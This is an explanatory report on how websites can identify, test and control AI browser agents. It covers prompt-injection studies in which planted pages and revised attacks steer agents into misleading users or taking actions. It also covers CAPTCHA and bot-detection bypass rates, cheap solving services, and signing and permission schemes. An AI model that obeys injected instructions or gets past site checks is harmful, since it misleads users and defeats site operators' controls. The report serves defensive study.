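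These tests assume that the user is honest. The assumption is weakest for publishing, because a spammer who wants five hundred fake reviews can run their own agent instead of hijacking someone else's. Anthropic tests whether its models will carry out influence operations on their own, but criminals can pick a more compliant model, and sandbox tests can't measure how many people will try. For fake reviews, the history of spam is probably a better guide than agent benchmarks.

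### Attackers who can try again

Many benchmarks replay a fixed list of attacks. A real attacker can revise one that fails.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected prompt injections from live pages that a commercial browser agent had visited and tried them on seven models in a sandbox. Without changes, the injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4% of 1,024 tasks. The researchers then let an automated attacker make up to 64 attempts at each task, learning from the agent's reactions. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five models.

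Attackers found it easier to change what an agent told its user than what it did. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the revised attacks succeeded 41% of the time when the goal was to make the agent give a misleading answer, and 8% of the time when the goal was to make it change something, such as by altering a file or sending a message. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 29%. Read-only access therefore does more to protect a user's money and accounts than to protect the user from bad advice.

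The same weakness appears in products already in use. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted a malicious review page on a live website they controlled and asked four browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times per attack. With the main attack, Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the attacker's listing every time, Perplexity's Comet did so in 60% of trials and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. The agents didn't buy anything, but a user who trusted the recommendation might buy what the agent chose.

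The strongest models have become much harder to hijack. VentureBeat reported on an Anthropic system card from February 2026 in which a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. On attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, the rate over 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test, also over 15 attempts, and no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios.

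*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found that handwritten attacks failed in all 16 valid trials against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and likewise against GPT-5.4. Sixteen trials are too few to rule out occasional successes, since an attack that works 17% of the time would still fail 16 times in a row about 5% of the time.

A website usually can't tell whether an unverified agent runs on Opus 5 or on Kimi K2, the model that gave in most often in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Progress at the leading companies therefore strengthens the case for relaxing restrictions on operators a site can identify, but not on anonymous ones.

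These rates also don't show how often an agent would encounter an attack on an ordinary shopping trip. Chen and colleagues found working injections on 58,036 of about 1.09 million pages, or 5.3%, but automatic filters had already flagged those pages as suspicious. The share across the whole web must be far lower, and it will change if attackers find hijacking agents profitable.

### Asking a person first

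In 2025, OpenAI's browser agent Operator asked for confirmation in 94% of test cases, including every financial transaction. This protection depends on the user spotting a bad request.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI reviewer referred to it, which included all seven of these. A third group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action.

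| Unrequested action | Approved when asked about everything | Approved after AI review | Approved under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |

People who judged every action stopped about 60% of the unrequested ones. Those with standing rules stopped only about 40%, mainly because they chose "ask" for four-fifths of their rules and then approved the actions when asked. The last column leaves out people who had chosen "never", so it overstates how permissive that group was as a whole. Some approvals were reasonable, since a traveller may want the insurance. But the public post revealed to strangers that the user was away from home, and at least a fifth of each group allowed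 it when asked.

The information displayed in the prompt makes a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Some unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the agent filled the file with the raw invoices several steps earlier.

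| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

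Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from the last row over the one before it was small enough to be due to chance.

The worked example assumed a confirmation step that stops 80% of harmful attempts and blocks 10% of legitimate ones. In this experiment, the shortest prompt stopped 45% and blocked 8%, while the best display stopped 76% and blocked 14%. With every other number unchanged, the short prompt would gain about $9,500 a month on instant transfers and lose about $3,100 on disputable card purchases. The best display would gain about $19,500 and lose about $1,800. Even the short prompt would do better than the blunt gate on both kinds of payment. However, 10,000 confirmations with the best display, at 33 seconds each, would take customers about 92 hours.

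Those estimates are probably too optimistic. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, compared with one in 200 in the worked example, and people who see 199 harmless prompts for every harmful one will probably pay less attention. Twelve or eighteen decisions are also too few to test this loss of attention, known as approval fatigue.

The evidence on fatigue is less direct. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents that work with files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that asking for approval of every action can let more harm through than asking less often. That result comes from a model, not tests on people, but Perplexity and Anthropic both name approval fatigue as a core weakness, according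 to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Google DeepMind also expects attackers to cause it deliberately. Limited attention is a further reason to reserve human approval for actions such as large, irreversible payments, as Shavit and colleagues suggest.

*APort Vault* (2026) tested 14 models in a simulated bank by replaying 4,371 attacks that people had written for a public contest. An optional software layer checks each transfer against the account's rules and blocks any that they don't permit, even if the attacker has persuaded the model to make it. The layer can't check whether the user wanted a permitted payment. At one level of the contest, 809 of 1,293 attack prompts led all 14 models to pay, and every payment went to a recipient on the approved list.

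Hossain and colleagues built a more elaborate check, which tracks where the contents of a file came from. It cut the share of runs with a harmful outcome from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. Both checks rely on the user's limits, which a shop usually can't see, so the agent's operator or the user's bank is better placed to run them.

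## Tests of CAPTCHAs and bot detection

A site can use a CAPTCHA without help from the agent's operator or the user's bank, which is one reason CAPTCHAs have lasted more than twenty years. Researchers have been breaking them for most of that time, so there is good evidence about whether software can pass them. There is much less evidence about how often attackers try, or where they go when a site turns them away.

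### Twenty years of puzzles

*CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (von Ahn, Blum, Hopper and Langford, 2003) proposed that sites ask each visitor to solve a problem that people find easy but AI researchers have not yet solved. A site can tell people from machines this way until somebody writes software that passes the test. Such software would be an advance in AI, but it would also leave fewer problems that sites could use as CAPTCHAs.

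Attackers could already pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. Motoyama and colleagues studied this market in 2010 and treated a CAPTCHA as an economic barrier, which works only while solving it costs more than the attacker gains by getting through.

By 2023, software could solve common types of CAPTCHA as well as people could. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their results with those of published automated attacks.

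| Type | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Bots: seconds | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | Under 1 | 99.8% |
| Google image puzzle | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha image puzzle | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |

The comparison is a little unfair to people. For distorted text, "accuracy" means that participants agreed with each other, and average agreement rose from 65% to 85% when the researchers ignored capitalization. The checkbox figures match the share of participants whom Google let through without an image puzzle, so they probably don't measure mistakes. Even so, people had no clear lead on any type of CAPTCHA.

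Software's progress in solving CAPTCHAs is clearest for reCAPTCHA v2, Google's test that asks visitors to pick out pictures of buses or traffic lights. Software solved about 71% of its image challenges in 2016, according to Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) reported a success rate of 83%, at about 20 seconds per challenge. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, solved 100% of the challenges. They also found no significant difference in how many challenges people and bots had to solve before Google let them in.

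Sivakorn and Gottlieb then cut the cost to almost nothing, passing 92.6% of 500 live sessions with free models on an ordinary laptop. The models solved only 58% of one kind of puzzle and 43.5% of the other, but a visitor who fails one puzzle usually gets another. To measure how well its CAPTCHA works, a site should therefore count the sessions bots pass rather than the puzzles they solve.

### What AI agents can pass

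Those programs only solve CAPTCHAs, while a general agent also has to find the puzzle on a busy page, click in the right place and submit the answer. In *AgentBay* (2025), agents failed 36% of the time when they met a CAPTCHA, and a person who took over needed 15 to 20 seconds to finish.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, then made the conditions harder. The table lists the three strongest models on plain pages.

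| Condition | Types of puzzle | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 10 | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Page with distracting content | 10 | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Harder versions | 5 | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Site also checks the clicks and drags | 8 | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

The last row is the most useful to a site. On the same eight types of puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer 88% of the time, but usually without a convincing record of how it reached that answer. Newer models have replaced all three, so current agents probably do better.

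New puzzles may help for a while. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) describes designs that people passed 98.8% of the time and the best agent passed 5.9% of the time. But agents can learn a new format quickly once trained on it. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used training to raise a small open model's success rate on their puzzles from 11.4% to 71.7%. That was slightly higher than the best of three commercial models but well below people's 94.1%.

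In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents to test sites with different protections, including a puzzle. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, which ran on the user's own computer, got past every protection, although Claude for Chrome did so with only one of the two models tested. ChatGPT Agent solved the puzzle but got stuck at Turnstile, a Cloudflare check that examines the browser in the background. A proof-of-work page, which makes the visitor's computer do a calculation, stopped none of the agents. Simple download programs failed every challenge, including the proof-of-work page.

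Some agents fail bot-detection challenges because their operators want them to. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to log in to protected test pages. Perplexity's Comet refused every time, on the grounds that it might be bypassing a security check. Challenges work best against agents whose operators would probably have respected a simple request to keep them out.

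### What a pass costs and what it gains

Attackers can also pay commercial services to solve CAPTCHAs. Ousat and colleagues tested seven, which charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand solutions. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 in all 100 trials. Only two offered to solve hCaptcha. On its harder setting, one succeeded every time and the other 58% of the time.

Paying a service to solve a CAPTCHA therefore costs half a cent at most. General-purpose AI agents cost more in 2025. One that Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite solved 60.7% of challenges at 2.4 cents per attempt, or about 4 cents per success. An attacker with an AI agent would have saved money by paying a service to solve the CAPTCHAs.

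The attacker's gain varies too much for a single figure, so the gains here are invented.

| Action | Gain to the attacker | One pass at $5.00 per thousand | One pass at $0.10 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reselling a scalped ticket | $50 | 0.01% of the gain | 0.0002% of the gain |
| Publishing a spam post | 2 cents | 25% of the gain | 0.5% of the gain |
| Scraping a page | 0.05 cents | 10 times the gain | 20% of the gain |

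A challenge gives the ticket seller almost no protection. Even at the top price, the reseller could buy 10,000 passes with the profit from one ticket. A challenge also gives almost no protection against a fraudulent purchase worth hundreds of dollars. In the formula for a gate's value, g is therefore close to zero against anyone willing to pay half a cent for a pass.

At the top price, CAPTCHAs seem to protect a site well against scraping only if it asks for a new pass on every page. Most sites ask once per visit. If one pass opens a hundred pages, the cost falls to 10% of the gain, and the scraper makes a profit. Challenging every page would restore the protection, but each image puzzle would take an honest reader 15 to 26 seconds.

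Publishing has the same problem when the challenge comes at sign-up. A spammer who passes once and then posts fifty times pays a hundredth of a cent per post, even at the top price. A challenge before each post would cost spammers more, but regular contributors would also have to solve one every time.

Some attackers want to hurt a hotel rather than make money. One of them could hold 200 rooms without paying for them by buying $1 worth of CAPTCHA solutions. A CAPTCHA would barely slow this attack, but a deposit would make it expensive.

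Challenges deter attackers more when most attempts fail. If one in a thousand stolen passwords opens an account and each attempt requires solving a new challenge, an attacker paying the top price of $5 per thousand solves spends $5 per account. That could make low-value accounts unprofitable, but it evidently doesn't stop everyone. Ousat and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 groups that test stolen passwords in bulk, in which 65% of attacks used solving services and home internet addresses.

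CAPTCHAs are still most useful for low-value actions that each require a new challenge, such as commenting on a small blog or sending a message through a contact form. They also block simple scripts whose owners haven't paid a solving service. For payments and scarce bookings, a site needs a check that costs attackers more to pass as the value of the action rises.

### Scoring the visitor

Many sites have replaced the puzzle with a score. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows the visitor nothing and rates each visit from 0 to 1, based on signals from the browser and the visitor's behaviour. The site chooses a cut-off, which is 0.5 by default. Ousat and colleagues found one of four major bot-detection services on 35,786 popular sites, and 67% of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3.

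Passing scores are harder to buy than puzzle solutions. The seven solving services reached the cut-off in 23% of attempts on average, and the best reached it in 63%.

But the score seems to depend heavily on whether Google recognises the browser. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, agents scored 0.1 and failed in unfamiliar browsers, but the same agents scored at least 0.7 in a browser with an established Google account. Plesner and colleagues also found evidence that Google relies heavily on cookies and browsing history. A local agent has these from the start, so a score can help keep out anonymous traffic but is much worse at telling a customer from the customer's agent.

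Results also differ between test sites. Fayolle and colleagues found that even ordinary browser-automation software passed reCAPTCHA v3, perhaps because they ran it from a university network with a good reputation. A site should test a scoring service on its own traffic before relying on it.

### Recognising agents by their browsers and behaviour

A browser fingerprint combines details such as screen size, installed fonts and time zone. A behavioural fingerprint records how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) collected both kinds of fingerprint from seven agents and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and wrote forum posts on a test site.

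The researchers trained a classifier to tell the students from the agents and the agents from each other. They measured its performance with an F1 score, which is 1 when the classifier makes no mistakes and falls when it misses cases or raises false alarms.

| What the classifier saw | All three tasks in training | Lowest score on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | Not tested |
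| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Behaviour worked so well because the agents did little to imitate people. Their pointers jumped straight to each button, for example, while the students' pointers travelled across the page. This advantage may disappear if operators make their agents move more naturally. The browser fingerprint was weaker mainly because it did not always distinguish one agent from another, which matters less to a site that only needs to tell whether a visitor is a person.

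The classifier needed about a minute of activity to perform at its best with both kinds of evidence. As in Loosemore's test of Muse, that could be early enough to stop a purchase or a review, but a scraper may have finished copying by then.

Commercial protection did worse in the same study. With Cloudflare's free controls on, six of the seven agents still completed the tasks. The exception was Manus, which Cloudflare lists as a verified bot and probably blocked because it identified itself. If sites block only the agents that identify themselves, operators have a reason to stop identifying them. Cloudflare's paid products may do better.

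Fingerprints can also suggest which product has visited. Fayolle and colleagues could tell all six of their agents apart, and *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also attributes visits to particular agent systems. A site could use this to notice that one product is behaving badly, but not to identify the customer responsible.

Low false-alarm rates in these experiments are encouraging but not very informative. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) tested four classifiers on shopping visits, and none mistook a person for software. But the test included only 24 human visits, all by the same four participants. Even a detector that wrongly flags one human visit in ten would raise no false alarms in 24 independent visits about 8% of the time. Wang and colleagues had more human data, but only from undergraduates.

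Small error rates matter on a busy site. Suppose 100,000 visits include 2,000 by unverified agents, and a detector catches 99% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It would flag 1,980 agents and 980 people. If 0.5% of the agents are harmful, as in the earlier worked example, only about ten of the 2,960 flagged visits would come from harmful agents. A site would do better to show flagged visitors a confirmation step than to block them all.

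### What challenges cost people

An attacker can buy 10,000 CAPTCHA solutions for $1 to $50. At the speeds that Searles and colleagues measured, 10,000 customers would spend a total of 42 to 72 hours solving one image puzzle each. If only 1% of them gave up, and each lost customer would have brought in $10 of profit, the shop would lose $1,000.

The share of people who leave because of a CAPTCHA is uncertain. In a follow-up study, Searles and colleagues asked participants to solve ten CAPTCHAs, and 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) dropped out. Those who were given the CAPTCHAs while creating accounts were 120% more likely to leave than those whose stated task was to solve them. But the study had no group without CAPTCHAs, so some might have left anyway. A single CAPTCHA at a checkout probably drives away far fewer than 30% of customers.

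On average, people took 0.09 seconds longer for each additional year of age. A 70-year-old would therefore take under four seconds longer than a 30-year-old, which is a nuisance but rarely a reason to give up.

CAPTCHAs can shut disabled users out completely. Someone who can't see an image puzzle can't solve it, and a slider puzzle requires precise control of a pointer or finger. Time limits make this worse. A reCAPTCHA v2 session expires after about two minutes without an answer, and the visitor has to start again.

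Audio puzzles help some blind users, but they are slow and exclude people who can't hear them. Searles and colleagues cite an earlier study in which audio puzzles took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 seconds for distorted text. Ousat and colleagues note that ordinary speech recognition software can also solve them. An audio version therefore gives bots another way into a site, but some customers can't use the site without one.

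Behavioural detection has its own risks for disabled users. Mouse movement was one of the strongest signs that a user was human in the study by Wang and colleagues, but many people who rely on a screen reader or keyboard never use a mouse. A detector trained only on students might mistake these users for agents.

Blocking agents can create another barrier for blind people. An agent could help a blind customer use a badly designed booking site, but an image puzzle could stop the agent, and the customer couldn't solve it by hand as the MacStories reviewer could. Sites that use challenges should offer an alternative, such as a code sent to the customer's phone or help from staff.

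### Tests that let agents in

Some services want to admit AI agents and keep out simpler programs. A script can send thousands of junk requests for almost nothing, while an agent uses computing power on each one. Several developers have therefore built reverse CAPTCHAs, meant to be easy for agents and hard for everyone else.

The first attempts were too simple. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *ACAPTCHA* that many asked visitors to do calculations that a ten-line script could manage. Their own test requires the visitor to understand written instructions, take several actions in the right order and remember information between steps, all within a time limit too short for people.

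In Xu and Li's reading test, the site generates a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words from a template and asks a question about it. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two simple scripts scored 21% and 4%. The models typically took between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds.

The better script succeeds 21% of the time, so it has about a 69% chance of passing at least once if a site allows five tries with a new question each time. The site would need to limit attempts or discard the questions that simple scripts can answer.

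Even a stronger test would not reveal the visitor's intentions. Xu and Li acknowledge that a malicious agent can pass, and that an attacker could use a language model for the test and then switch to a cheap script. They suggest limiting what each pass allows and how long it lasts, which would make the attacker pay for the model more often. Honest users' agents would also have to take the test more often.

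Reverse tests also leave a site with no one to hold responsible. A pass is evidence that a language model took part, but it doesn't identify the operator or the user, or show what the user authorised. A thief's agent and a customer's agent might run on the same model and give the same answers. If an agent books a room and nobody arrives, the hotel has no one to charge, so it needs other evidence of identity, such as a signed request from the operator.

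## What signed agent identity proves and what it leaves open

A signed request gives a site an identifier it can recognise when the agent returns, which a CAPTCHA can't do. Web Bot Auth is the leading scheme for signing requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out its current draft. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

### One signed request

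Suppose an agent wants to book a room at hotel.example, and the company that runs the agent owns the domain agent.example.

1. The operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a standard address on agent.example.
2. The agent writes its request to the hotel. It adds the address of the operator's keys and a list of what the signature will cover. The list includes at least the hotel's domain, the times when the signature starts and expires, and a code for the key.
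3. The agent signs those items with the private key and sends everything to the hotel.
4. The hotel fetches the public key from agent.example, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks that the signature matches and hasn't expired.
5. If the check succeeds, the hotel can admit, limit or block agent.example by name.

The fourth step is essential because anyone can write "agent.example" in a request. The name is evidence of who sent the request only after the site finds a key at that domain that matches the signature.

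A valid signature proves that the sender holds the private key matching a public key that agent.example publishes. According to Meunier and Major, the site still can't tell who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone approved the request. A fraudster can register a domain, sign every request correctly, and register another domain if sites block the first. Signatures are therefore more useful for admitting agents with a good record than for keeping out agents with a bad one.

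A signature doesn't show whether an agent has been hijacked, either. If a malicious review causes the agent to book the wrong hotel, the operator's machine signs the booking as usual.

The minimum signature can also cover only the hotel's domain, in which case it stays valid for any page and any action on that site until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Someone who obtained a signed price check could attach the same signature to a booking. Encryption hides requests from most outsiders, but an intermediary that handles the hotel's traffic could still see them.

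An agent can prevent most of this by also signing the type of request, the page address and a one-time number, provided the site remembers which numbers it has seen. The signature still doesn't cover the body of the request, which could hold the dates, price and delivery address, unless the agent adds a digest of the contents. Meunier and Major made the digest optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. That is sensible for comparing fares, but a site that takes bookings or payments should ask agents to sign all of these items, including the digest.

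Stolen keys are another weakness, because the draft has no way to revoke them. The operator can delete a stolen key from its file, but sites may keep using saved copies. In the draft's example, sites can keep a copy for 24 hours, so a thief could use the key for up to a day after the operator deletes it.

Web Bot Auth is already in use but isn't yet a finished standard. The explainer *web-bot-auth* reports that OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent and that Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel check signatures. It gives April 30, 2026 as the deadline for sending the specifications to the leadership of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Meunier and Major were still revising their draft in August. They had described the June version as informational, but they intended the August version to become a standard.

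### Whose money, and how much of it

Payment companies have built further layers that identify the customer or record what the customer allowed.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, but Visa vets the agents first. The signature also covers the particular page and shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and the agent can pass on details that help a shop recognise an existing customer. *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (poppy.md, 2026) classes Visa's scheme as proof of the agent's identity, with other schemes needed to establish how far the customer has let the agent act.

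Mastercard launched agent tokens in April 2025. A token replaces the card number and works only for a particular agent, within limits the cardholder has agreed to. A thief who copied the token would have trouble spending it elsewhere. The bank can also see that an agent made the purchase.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) followed in September 2025. It records the user's permission in signed documents called mandates. A user who is present for the purchase signs the final basket and price. For a later purchase by the agent, the user signs instructions in advance, for example to book any flight to Lisbon under $400. Another mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part.

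Of the three, AP2 gives the most direct evidence of authority. If the agent spends $600 on the flight, the mandate shows that it broke the $400 limit, although who bears the loss is a legal question. A mandate also caps what a hijacked agent can spend. But it doesn't stop the agent from booking a worse flight for $390, just as the payment rules in the APort Vault bank simulation couldn't stop unwanted payments to approved recipients.

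### Permission to use an account

Payment mandates don't cover other things an agent can do in an account, such as cancelling a reservation or reading old invoices. In October 2026, Meta and Sierra, which makes AI customer-service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol (nicknamed Poppy) to cover these.

Poppy gives an agent narrower access than an ordinary login does. A company that adopts it publishes a file listing the permissions an agent can request. The user signs in on the company's own page and chooses which permissions to grant, and the agent gets only those. A company can also let the agent sign in with the user's password, but the company still sets the limits. The Personal Agent Protocol website gives the example of a hotel that lets any agent search for rooms, shows reservations only after the user has signed in, and requires the user's approval for a booking.

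The file can also label each permission by how much the permitted action changes. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026) reproduces an example from the specification that labels permission to read orders "none" and permission to return items or change bookings "irreversible". A cautious agent could use these labels to decide when to ask its user. But the company writes them, and its view of what it can undo may differ from the customer's.

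Poppy has spread quickly, at least nominally. It went through four drafts in a month, according to *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (Lane, 2026), and version 1.0 came out on November 13. Sierra's *Bret Taylor* page says it is enabled for all Muse users and Shopify merchants. When Park checked three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury four days later, all four were still publishing version 0.4 files. The two versions are incompatible, so an agent that supports only 1.0 couldn't have used any of those files.

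Companies also differ in what they let agents do. Mercury lets agents check balances and request transfers, which it sends only after they pass the account's approval policy. Turkish Airlines lets them look up fares and retrieve bookings, but is still developing in-conversation purchases. Sierra also lists the lender Synchrony, which Park found was only exploring the idea.

Poppy plans to add signed approvals and payments tied to those approvals, but doesn't offer either yet. A hotel that requires a guest's approval for a booking therefore can't get signed proof of that approval through Poppy. The hotel has to ask the guest directly or trust that the agent's operator did.

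### Cloudflare's proposals

Cloudflare approaches the problem from the site's side. Its November position paper is based on the principle that users and sites keep their responsibilities to each other when an agent acts between them, which it calls the Intermediation Principle. Rijo reports that the paper also proposes a four-level scale of user identity and a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the work to standards bodies. Cloudflare hasn't named the members, so the coalition's support is hard to judge.

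The hashed user ID is more developed. Cloudflare makes it by scrambling a person's username on a site, and the result is different for each domain. In October, Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) described using these IDs against account fraud. A month later, the company presented them as a way to block one account behind a shared agent.

Because the ID comes from a username, it doesn't help with guest checkout or with scraping public pages. A shop also can't use it to detect that a person it blocked has opened a new account under another name, or to check whether the account's real owner sent the agent. The ID does make it easier to act against a known account after harm has occurred, which is useful for bookings and reviews, where an abuser may need the same account more than once.

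### What a site can ask of agents

Unlike the schemes so far, which give a site information about its visitor, a permission manifest lists what the site allows the visitor to do. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a small file called agent-permissions.json, which an agent reads before it uses a page. In the paper's example, a travel site lets an assistant check seat availability but requires human approval before the assistant confirms or pays for a booking.

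Some rules apply to particular buttons and links. A hotel could let agents press "Search" freely but mark "Confirm booking" as needing a person. One sample rule lets an agent press a "Post" button up to ten times an hour. Other rules are in ordinary language, such as an instruction to add "_bot" to the username of any account the agent creates. The file can also direct agents to an API, and a site can set different rules for individual pages.

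A manifest is easy to set up, but like robots.txt it depends on voluntary compliance. The site also can't see whether a person approved the booking. Marro and colleagues expect operators to comply where their interests match the site's. They note that web scrapers often ignore robots.txt because they want as much data as possible. A shopping agent has more reason to cooperate with a hotel it may use again. Manifests therefore suit bookings much better than bulk copying, and they probably appeal less to sites funded by advertising.

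A manifest could also make enforcement simpler. An agent that presses "Confirm booking" 50 times in a minute without approval has broken a published rule, so the site can block it without blocking others. The site still needs a server-side limit to stop those bookings from going through.

### When one person must count once

A site sometimes needs to know that 500 accounts belong to 500 people, such as for reviews, votes or tickets with a limit per customer. Neither a signature nor a payment mandate proves this, since one person can own many domains, cards and accounts.

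Personhood credentials are meant to fill this gap. Steven Adler and colleagues, who developed the idea in 2024, require that an issuer give each person only one credential and that sites be unable to use it to identify that person or track them across sites. The issuer first checks that the applicant is a real person without an existing credential, for instance by meeting them or scanning their iris. The person's device can then prove to a review site that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. The device also produces a pseudonym that stays the same on that site but differs everywhere else, so the site would notice a second review under the same credential.

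An agent could present its user's credential, so a site could enforce one review per person without banning agents. But the credential wouldn't show that the person wrote the review or that the review is honest. People could also rent out their credentials. At a hypothetical $5 per rental, 500 fake reviews would cost $2,500, compared with $2.50 for 500 CAPTCHA solutions at their top price of half a cent each. The credential would stop many spammers, but perhaps not a hotel that expects to earn more than $2,500 from better ratings.

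Coverage is the bigger problem. No issuer reaches most internet users, so a site that required a credential today would turn away nearly all its customers. If a site accepted several issuers, it would reach more people, but some of them would hold several credentials.

The table sets out what a site needs to know for each kind of action and which scheme could supply it.

| Surface | Operator | User | Authority | One person only |
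|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Web Bot Auth, Visa | Visa's customer details, Mastercard's token | AP2 mandate, Mastercard's limits | Rarely needed |
| Booking | Web Bot Auth | Poppy sign-in, hashed user ID | Poppy permissions | Personhood credential, if there is a limit per customer |
| Publishing | Web Bot Auth | Poppy sign-in, hashed user ID | Poppy permissions | Personhood credential |
| Scraping public pages | Web Bot Auth | Rarely needed | The site's own permission matters more | Useful only for limits per person |

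Payments have the most complete set of schemes. The column that matters most for publishing depends on the one that is least developed. For scraping, a site needs to know little beyond the operator's name, but the scrapers it most wants to identify have no reason to give it.

### Gatekeepers, anonymity and local agents

Critics worry that a few large companies will decide which agents can use the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signatures but objects to Cloudflare controlling the programme that turns them into a widely trusted approval. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* page requires verified agents to identify themselves honestly and not abuse their access. Both conditions are reasonable, but Cloudflare judges whether an agent has met them and also sells the tools that block agents.

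Neely (2026) makes a similar point about Poppy in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*. An open standard may be free while the money goes to whoever sets the default permissions or takes part in the session when a payment occurs. Neely suggests that businesses ask whether an uncertified agent, or one that uses a different payment system, could still reach them. Competition may limit this power somewhat. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, reports that Stripe and Shopify already belonged to a rival protocol run by Visa when Poppy launched.

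Nobody needs Cloudflare's approval to use Web Bot Auth. Any developer can publish a key, and any site can check it directly. *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026), one developer's draft, goes further and proposes signed delegation from a person to an agent with no central registry or trusted third party. In practice, though, a small hotel that sees a valid signature from an unknown domain learns almost nothing useful, so it will probably rely on a list that a large company maintains. It could reduce this dependence by offering unknown agents other terms, such as a deposit.

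Signing also reduces anonymity. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and advise against using the protocol for agents meant to stay anonymous. They forbid operators from tying a key to a particular person, which protects individual users of a large service, but the signature still reveals to the site which service they use.

sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises the underlying problem as a choice of two out of three: a system for limiting requests can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but not all three. Ordinary browsing is largely decentralised and anonymous, which makes abusers hard to hold to account. Web Bot Auth gives up anonymity for the operator. Cloudflare has proposed anonymous credentials as another option. An issuer might give each user of an agent 100 tokens a day, and a site would accept one per request without learning who spent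 it. One abusive user would run out of tokens while everyone else on the same platform could carry on. The cost is that sites and users have to trust the issuer.

PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* warns that once sites can check anonymous proofs, they may demand others, such as proof that the visitor has a Google account. Site operators who only want to slow down scraping have no good reason to ask for proof of personhood, and regulators could hold them to that.

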